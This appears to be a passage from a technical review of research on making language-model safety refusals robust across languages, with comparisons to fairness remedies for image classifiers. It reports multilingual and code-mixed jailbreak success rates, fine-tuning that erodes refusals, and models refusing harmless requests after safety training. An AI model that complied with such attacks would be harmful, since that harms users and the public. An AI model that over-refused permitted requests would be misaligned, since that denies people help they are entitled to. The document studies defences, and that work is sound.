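Later methods clearly even out robustness with smaller trade-offs, but their exact order is uncertain, partly because each comparison comes from a team promoting its own method. DAFA's 30.5% and FAAL's 33.6% are not directly comparable because Lee and colleagues reported averages over 15 versions of each network, while Zhang and colleagues reported their best results. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so a worst-class figure near 34% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the difference between FAAL and the confusion penalty. FAAL and CFA also average the network's parameters, which may explain part of their advantage. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), which presents another method based on distributionally robust optimisation,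 reports higher worst-class robustness than WAT under three attacks, though WAT's average was slightly higher.

Some methods can repair an already trained network. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger TRADES network, WRN-34-10, that began at 52.5% on average and 23.2% on its worst class. FRL and a version of FAAL that also perturbs the network's parameters both raised the worst class to 35.4%. FRL took 80 passes through the data and lowered the average to 50.0%, while FAAL took two passes and left the average at 52.5%. The confusion penalty, also with two passes, raised the average to 53.5% and the worst class to 36.3%.

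The result depends on the starting network. On a more robust version, which started at 56.2% on average and 25.8% on the worst class, FRL raised the worst class by 2 points but lowered the other nine by about 11 points each. FAAL raised the worst class to 37.0%, and the confusion penalty raised it to 37.6%, but this time both lowered the average by about 2 points.

### Harder data sets and stronger networks

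Some remedies fail when the worst class has almost no protection to begin with. On STL-10, Lee and colleagues found that WAT cut average robust accuracy from 31.4% to 27.0% and worst-class robust accuracy from 7.7% to 6.7%. DAFA raised worst-class robust accuracy to 10.7%, while the average fell to 30.0%.

With more classes, the worst-class figure becomes too noisy to be useful. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so DAFA's improvement from 1.3% to 2.3% amounts to one image. Tiny-ImageNet has 50 per class, so the confusion penalty's improvement from 0% to 4% amounts to two images. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting results for the worst tenth of classes on those two data sets.

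A better network can help the worst class as much as a fairness remedy does. Jin and colleagues tested a very large network, WRN-70-16, which another team had trained with a million extra computer-generated images and no fairness remedy. It scored 35.1% on its worst CIFAR-10 class, about the same as the small network with the confusion penalty, but averaged 63.3% compared with the small network's 49.7%. Adding the penalty to the large network raised its worst-class score to 39.3% and lowered its average by only 0.6 points. A developer with more data and a larger network can therefore protect the worst class better with little loss on the others, though in this test that class was still 23 points below average.

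## Whether those remedies work for safeguards in language models

Several ideas behind the remedies for image models also reduce harmful answers from language models, but there is less evidence that they make protection more even. The strongest results come from adding safety data in many languages, which cut attack success on three models in nearly every language tested, but one of those models then refused many more harmless requests outside English. Copying a model's English behaviour into other languages also seems to help, though how much depends on how researchers score answers that are neither harmful nor clear refusals.

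### What the image methods take for granted

Methods such as group DRO and FAAL rely on four conditions that hold on CIFAR-10 but only partly for chatbots: every training example has a known group, the groups encountered in use are the ones in the training set, a higher loss means weaker protection, and the attack stays within a fixed limit.

On CIFAR-10, the group is the label that the network learns to predict. Software can identify the language of most chatbot requests, but an English sentence with two Zulu words belongs to no single language. Ifebi and colleagues found that such mixtures often get past refusals. A request may imply its target without naming it. The developer usually doesn't know who is asking, and collecting users' race or religion to balance the training would raise privacy problems. Kinds of harm need extra labelling too. The two collections behind MSafeTemp did not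 share a detailed set of categories, so Neuwinger and colleagues had to sort the requests into a common scheme.

The groups also can't all be listed in advance. MSafeTemp has training data in 44 languages, an unusually large number, but chatbots receive requests in many more. Group DRO can't give extra weight to a language with no training examples. Combining several kinds of group leaves more gaps, since 44 languages, 16 target groups and 10 kinds of harm would make 7,040 combinations, and a safety dataset of a few thousand examples would leave most of them empty.

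Losses are harder to compare between languages than between classes of image. In safety fine-tuning, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the reference refusal. That can happen because the model tends to comply or because it writes the language badly. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English and Yoruba but answers a fifth of those in Greek. Its average loss per token might be 0.2 in English, 0.5 in Greek and 1.0 in Yoruba, where it makes spelling and grammar mistakes. Starting from equal weights, one update of group DRO with a step size of 1 gives weights of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49. Yoruba gets the largest weight although the model already refuses there, and Greek, the only language with a safety problem, gets much less.

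The fixed limit on attacks has no good equivalent for translation, because a limited shift in the embeddings of an English request doesn't turn it into a Swahili one. Some methods set a larger limit for hard classes of images. Doing the same for Swahili embeddings would strengthen training around the Swahili prompts a developer already has, but it wouldn't supply prompts the developer lacks.

Some image methods have no obvious counterpart for language models. DAFA and the confusion penalty act on pairs of classes that the network confuses with each other, such as cats and dogs. A chatbot that answers a harmful request in Swahili has treated the request as harmless, which is the same mistake in every language and does not involve confusing Swahili with English.

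### Group DRO for examples that models forget

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, applied group DRO to a different problem, the uneven loss of safety training when a model is fine-tuned further. Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-tuned model on their own data, which can undo its refusals. A few harmful examples can be enough, and even harmless data does some damage. Chen and colleagues found that the damage is mostly to particular safety examples, which the model forgets repeatedly.

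To find the vulnerable examples, they fine-tuned a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. At intervals, they tested it on the requests from its own safety training. They labeled a request "vulnerable" if the model answered it safely at the start but harmfully at any later check. The rest, a much larger group, were labeled "invulnerable". The vulnerable examples overlapped substantially when the fine-tuning task or the share of harmful data changed, so a trial run on one dataset can help predict which examples a model will forget when fine-tuned on another.

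The method then repeats the safety training with two changes. First, it trains the model to stay safe when its parameters shift, as they will when a customer fine-tunes it. For group $i$, the objective is

$$f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\rVert}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the group's ordinary loss, and $\epsilon_i$ is a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises this loss fastest. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to keep refusing after a shift. As in adversarial training, the perturbation $\epsilon_i$ is bounded, but it alters the model instead of the prompt.

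Second, a sampler chooses which group to train on at each step. It picks group $i$ with probability $q_i$, then updates that probability:

$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\,e^{\eta f_i/q_i}}{Z}$$

The other group's probability changes only through $Z$, which makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Dividing by $q_i$ compensates for the fewer updates that a low-probability group gets. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.5 and $\eta = 0.1$. If the sampler picks the vulnerable group and its objective is 0.8, that group's probability rises to 0.54. If the sampler then picks the other group and its objective is 0.4, the vulnerable group's probability falls only to 0.52. Over many steps, the sampler favours whichever group has the higher objective.

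The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after fine-tuning on each of four tasks, with 10% harmful data in each. The "best earlier defence" is whichever of three other methods did best on that task.

| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary safety training (%) | Best earlier defence (%) | Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
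| News topics (AG News) | 33.1 | 27.3 | 21.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 41.6 | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 30.5 | 32.5 | 27.1 |

Accuracy on the customer's task did not fall. The method still cut harmful answers from 23.1% to 12.4% when the film-review data contained nothing harmful. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut them from 33.1% to 22.1% after five passes through the data, although Chen and colleagues had worked out the groups on Llama.

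On the film-review task, a version of the method that ignored the groups gave 26.4% harmful answers, which was about half of the full method's improvement over ordinary training. Training on the vulnerable group alone gave 29.3%, and sampling each group in inverse proportion to its size gave 28.6%. Both were worse than ignoring the groups, so a fixed correction for group size worked less well than one that adapts. Randomly swapping a tenth of the examples between the groups raised the full method's rate only to 21.1%, which suggests that the group labels don't have to be perfect.

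This approach doesn't need group labels, because it finds the weak examples by tracking what the model forgets. However, the groups it finds are not languages or communities. The main results are averages over all the test requests, so they show less harm overall but not whether the gap between the two groups narrowed. The method might suit a team that wants to improve a chatbot's Hausa without weakening its refusals, though it could protect only Hausa examples already in the safety data.

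### More safety data in more languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested the simpler remedy of adding data. They fine-tuned several models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then applied DPO to answers sampled from a fine-tuned model. Harmful requests made up about 10% of the weighted fine-tuning data, harmless requests built to test refusal made up about 16%, and general instructions made up the rest. About 90% of the DPO pairs involved harmless requests, which helps explain why that stage reduced over-refusal.

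The table follows three instruction-tuned models through the two stages. Attack success is averaged across the non-English languages. The last column is 100 minus both attack success and over-refusal outside English. It is similar to refusal selectivity, but counts any answer that isn't harmful as a success.

| Model and stage | Attack success (%) | Harmless refused, English (%) | Harmless refused, other languages (%) | Combined score |
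|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3 | 20.8 | 10.3 | 79.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 83.6 |
| After DPO | 1.4 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 92.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 75.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 4.3 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 67.3 |
| After DPO | 2.9 | 10.1 | 19.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 79.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.7 | 6.4 | 14.1 | 84.2 |
| After DPO | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 92.7 |

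Apertus and Llama became much safer without refusing many more of these harmless requests. Olmo's combined score hardly changed, because most of its gain in safety came with extra refusals. It had refused harmless requests less often in other languages than in English, and after training it refused them about twice as often. Some of these refusals may be justified, since some of the "harmless" labels are doubtful, but that doesn't explain why Olmo's refusal rate rose so much more outside English.

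The training cut attack success in all 59 other languages on Apertus and Llama, and in all but Amharic on Olmo. Olmo's attack success in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. A possible reason is that Olmo had been too poor at Amharic to give useful harmful answers, and the training improved its Amharic more than its refusals. Olmo's average attack success fell to about a seventh of what it had been, but the rate in its worst language fell only from 38.6% (Korean) to 23.1% (Amharic), which the average alone would not show.

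Sixteen of the tested languages were not in the training data, but their average attack success rate fell almost as much as that of the other 43. On Apertus, it fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in the new languages and from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained ones. Some of the new languages are closely related to trained ones, such as Galician to Spanish and Bosnian to Croatian. But the rate also fell below 2% in Basque and Georgian, which have no close relatives in the training data.

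The results were weaker for some African languages. On Apertus, attack success fell to between 1.2% and 1.4% in Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili, all of which were in the training data. It fell only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, neither of which was in the training data. Transfer seems less reliable for languages the model knows poorly, so these may need their own safety data.

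The extra training also lowered Llama's score on English school maths problems from 84.0% to 68.5%, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may be due to the quality of the general instruction data. Llama's refusals on OR-Bench, an English test of over-refusal, rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although about 20% of the test's prompts may actually be harmful. Two other judges relabelled a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama, and both sets of labels showed that the full training reduced attack success, but by different amounts.

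This experiment supports adding data but doesn't test reweighting. A direct test would compare two training sets of the same size, one with fixed language weights and one that gives more weight to languages in which attacks often succeed.

### Preference training on attacks against minorities

Brito and colleagues tested whether training on attacks against some groups also protects a group left out of the training data. They removed every attack on Native Americans from their preference data, trained a Llama model of about one billion parameters on the rest, and tested it on about 2,000 attacks on Native Americans. The share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 32% to 73%.

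That rise is too large to be due to chance, but it has two possible explanations. The model may have learned that abuse is harmful whichever group it targets, as Brito and colleagues conclude, or it may have learned to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks. The same language model wrote all the attacks, using the same four strategies and 21 kinds of setting, so the held-out prompts resembled the training prompts in almost everything except the group targeted.

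A second experiment makes it less likely that jailbreak style is the full explanation. Brito and colleagues trained the model on three attack strategies and left out the one it resisted least, which presented the hate speech as an exercise in logic. After training, the model repelled 39% of the attacks that used the omitted strategy, up from 6%, so the protection partly carried over to a new style of attack.

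Neither experiment included harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have looked better than the trained one. A simple control could be to ask the model to play a historian and explain a treaty with a Native American nation. If the trained model refused such requests more often than it did before training, some of the apparent protection would be worse service for people asking about that group.

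Holding out Native Americans also makes this an easy test. Before training, the model repelled 32% of attacks on this group, only slightly below its average of 36%. Holding out people with disabilities, whom most of the larger models protected poorly, would better test whether training on other groups can help a neglected one. An improvement for one group also does not show that the gap between groups narrowed.

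### Copying the English safety margin

FAAL sets class weights according to how far each class is from correct classification. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, used a similar quantity for languages. They paired a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and measured how strongly a model preferred the safe one:

$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

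Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the safe answer, $y_l$ the unsafe one, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability the model gives each answer. Dividing by the number of tokens in each answer keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The result is the reward gap. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 1.58 in English, which means the typical token in the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as the typical token in the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the two were almost equally probable.

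The reward gap partly solves the problem of comparing losses across languages. A model that writes poor Swahili gives low probabilities to both safe and unsafe answers, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of this effect.

A larger gap usually came with fewer successful attacks, but the two were only loosely related. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese and Korean had similar gaps (0.36 and 0.29), but attacks succeeded 22% of the time in Chinese and 50% of the time in Korean. These figures come from only 100 requests per language.

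The training method, Multilingual Reward Gap Optimisation (MPO), pulls the gap in each target language towards the English one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\beta\,\text{RG}_{\text{target}} - \text{RG}_{\text{English}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h - h_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\bigr]$$

The goal is the English gap in a frozen copy of the original model, so it stays fixed. The second term protects the model's English abilities by keeping its internal activations for English requests, $h$, close to those in the frozen copy, $h_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ adjusts the scale. With $\beta = 1$, Swahili starts 1.53 below the goal and Arabic, whose gap was 0.60, starts 0.98 below. The method therefore pushes about one and a half times as hard on the Swahili gap as on the Arabic one. This works like reweighting, but the extra push fades as a language approaches the English value.

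Zhao and colleagues used MPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on 100 requests in each of seven languages, then tested it on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in several languages. Average attack success over six languages fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for DPO on the same data. In Swahili, attack success fell from 37.8% to 10.8% with MPO but only to 37.1% with DPO. MPO also reduced the gap between the best and worst languages from 38 points to 11. General ability in the target languages changed little.

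Neuwinger and colleagues found no such benefit when they retested a public version of the trained model. The average attack success rate across nine non-English languages was 3.3% for the original Llama and 3.9% after MPO. Training on MSafeTemp data lowered the rate to 0.9% in the same test, so there was room for improvement.

Zhao and colleagues counted anything except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, while Neuwinger and colleagues counted only harmful answers. Garbled text could explain some of the gap between their results in Swahili, but probably not in English, where the original model's attack success rate was 14.6% in Zhao's test and 1.6% in Neuwinger's. Zhao and colleagues probably counted some harmless advice as a successful attack. MPO may therefore have turned many unclear or harmless replies into plain refusals without preventing much harm.

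In a third comparison, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counted invalid answers as failures. On Llama-3-8B, MPO reduced the average attack success rate across ten languages from 21.2% to 11.8%. But it raised the rate from 14.0% to 22.2% in Bengali, which was in the training data, and from 10.8% to 14.9% in Thai, which was not.

### Learning from the model's own English behaviour

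Qin and colleagues proposed a method that needs translated requests but no written answers. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The student sees a harmful request only in the target language, such as Bengali. The teacher sees it in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token:

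$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x, x_{\text{en}}, C, y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the request in the target language, $x_{\text{en}}$ is its English version, $C$ is the instruction to the teacher, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The weight $w_t$ is larger when the teacher gives the next token a high probability and the student gives it a low one, as may happen where the teacher begins to refuse. The teacher stays frozen. Gradually updating it toward the student, at the fastest rate tried, raised attack success on Qwen-3-8B from 10.0% to 35.5%.

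The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered ten languages. The table shows attack success on MultiJail for Qwen-3-8B. The self-distillation column is for the version that trains on answers the teacher wrote.

| Language | Original (%) | Supervised training (%) | DPO (%) | MPO (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
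| Arabic | 12.7 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Korean | 13.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Bengali | 22.2 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Javanese | 19.7 | 35.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 17.5 |
| Swahili | 94.9 | 96.2 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 63.8 |
| Average of ten | 21.7 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 12.4 | 9.9 |

Supervised training on safe answers reduced attack success in eight of the ten languages, but not in Swahili or Javanese. The results for those two are somewhat misleading. They seem to show that the training left the weakest language unprotected and made the other much more vulnerable.

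The Swahili figure mostly reflects the scoring rule, at least after self-distillation. Of that method's 63.8%, only 6.7 points were unsafe answers and 57.1 were invalid ones, meaning unnatural or irrelevant text. Qin and colleagues don't give this split for the original model or for supervised training. In their example from the original model, it responded to a request about selling a daughter for sex as if it were a question about a wedding, then kept repeating a few Swahili words. Supervised training also seems to have damaged the model's Swahili. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, when guessing would give about 25%. The 96.2% therefore probably includes many nonsense answers, and it doesn't measure how often the model gave harmful ones.

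Replacing the judge would not settle this. Two other models relabelled answers on a second benchmark, but they used the same rule and also counted invalid answers as failures. People checked a sample of labels and agreed with more than 97% of them, but they saw only English translations of answers from the self-distilled models.

The rise in Javanese, from 19.7% to 35.9%, is harder to dismiss. Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible except in Swahili on the Qwen models, so most of the increase should be unsafe answers. The increase is also too large for the limited number of prompts to explain. But on the second benchmark, supervised training slightly lowered attack success in Javanese, from 18.0% to 16.6%, so the sharp rise may depend on the type of request or on something peculiar to one training run.

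Low attack success can also be misleading, because a model may lose knowledge during the same training. On Llama-3-8B, supervised training cut average attack success on MultiJail from 21.2% to 8.5%, but accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%, which is worse than guessing. Self-distillation on the student's own answers cut average attack success to 2.0% and left knowledge accuracy at 48.2%. It also cut attack success in Swahili, which was not in its training data, from 69.5% to 4.1%.

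Self-distillation gave the best average results in this comparison, apparently because the teacher was given extra information. On Llama-3-8B, attack success was 7.0% when the teacher had only the English request, 8.0% when it had only the instruction to reason in English, and 2.0% when it had both. The method can only pass on protection that a model already has in English, so it would do little for kinds of harm the model handles badly in every language. It also depends on good translations of the requests.

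### Adjusting the refusal threshold

Aziz and colleagues tried to repair refusals without retraining the model. They had found that harmful requests in low-resource languages often produce a recognisable but weak signal of harm, so they built a classifier to detect and strengthen that signal.

The classifier starts with one harmfulness direction from each of ten high-resource languages and keeps the ten strongest patterns among them. It measures a request's activations along each pattern and combines the ten numbers into a single score. A small set of examples in the target language helps to fit the classifier and set its threshold. When a request scores above the threshold, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise, it removes the direction, which makes refusal less likely.

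With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language, refusal selectivity averaged 54.5 points across six low-resource languages and three models. CAST and AdaSteer, two existing methods for steering activations, reached 33.6 and 6.8 points with the same data. CAST refused too few harmful requests, and AdaSteer refused too many harmless ones.

The untreated models, a more informative baseline, had a selectivity of 34.1 points in these languages. CAST was no better than leaving the models alone, while the new method gained about 20 points. Selectivity in high-resource languages was 86.8 points, so the new method closed about two-fifths of the gap.

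Fewer examples may sometimes be enough, since one or two of each kind often improved the classifier when it used a single harmfulness direction. For Qwen and Gemma, selectivity improved even when the threshold came only from high-resource languages, while Llama benefited from examples in the target language. Examples from one low-resource language could also help with another. For Gemma, the classifier's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harmful requests and false alarms, was 0.91 whether the examples came from the tested language or a different one. For Llama, it fell from 0.80 to 0.63 when the examples came from a different language.

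A system that uses a separate threshold for each language has to identify each request's language, so requests that mix languages could be a weak point. Better classification can't help when the model complies even after the system strengthens the signal, as Qwen often did in Amharic.

### How the counterparts compare

None of these experiments used languages or demographic groups as the groups in group DRO. The table matches each remedy for image models with the closest method tested on language models.

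| Image remedy | Closest counterpart | What the researchers tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Sampling the harder group (Chen and colleagues) | Safety examples that two models forget or retain during fine-tuning | Reduces average harm, but doesn't test languages or people |
| Different attack strengths for different classes | Parameter shifts computed for each group (Chen and colleagues) | The shifts together with group sampling | Protects against later fine-tuning; the benefit of separate shifts is unknown |
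| More training images | Safety data in 44 languages (Neuwinger and colleagues) | Attack success and over-refusal in up to 60 languages | Works in nearly every language, with more over-refusal in Olmo and weaker maths |
| More training images | Preference training on jailbreaks (Brito and colleagues) | One held-out target group and one held-out strategy on a small model | Promising, but needs harmless controls |
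| Weights based on class margins | Matching the English reward gap (Zhao and colleagues) | Three multilingual attack benchmarks | Large gains when only clear refusals count as safe, but none in a retest that counted harmful answers |
| Learning from a teacher's probabilities | Self-distillation from English (Qin and colleagues) | Ten languages, six of them absent from training | Best average in its comparison, but Swahili answers from Qwen stayed mostly unusable |
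| Moving the decision boundary | A threshold for each language (Aziz and colleagues) | Harmful and harmless requests in six low-resource languages | Closes about two-fifths of the selectivity gap |
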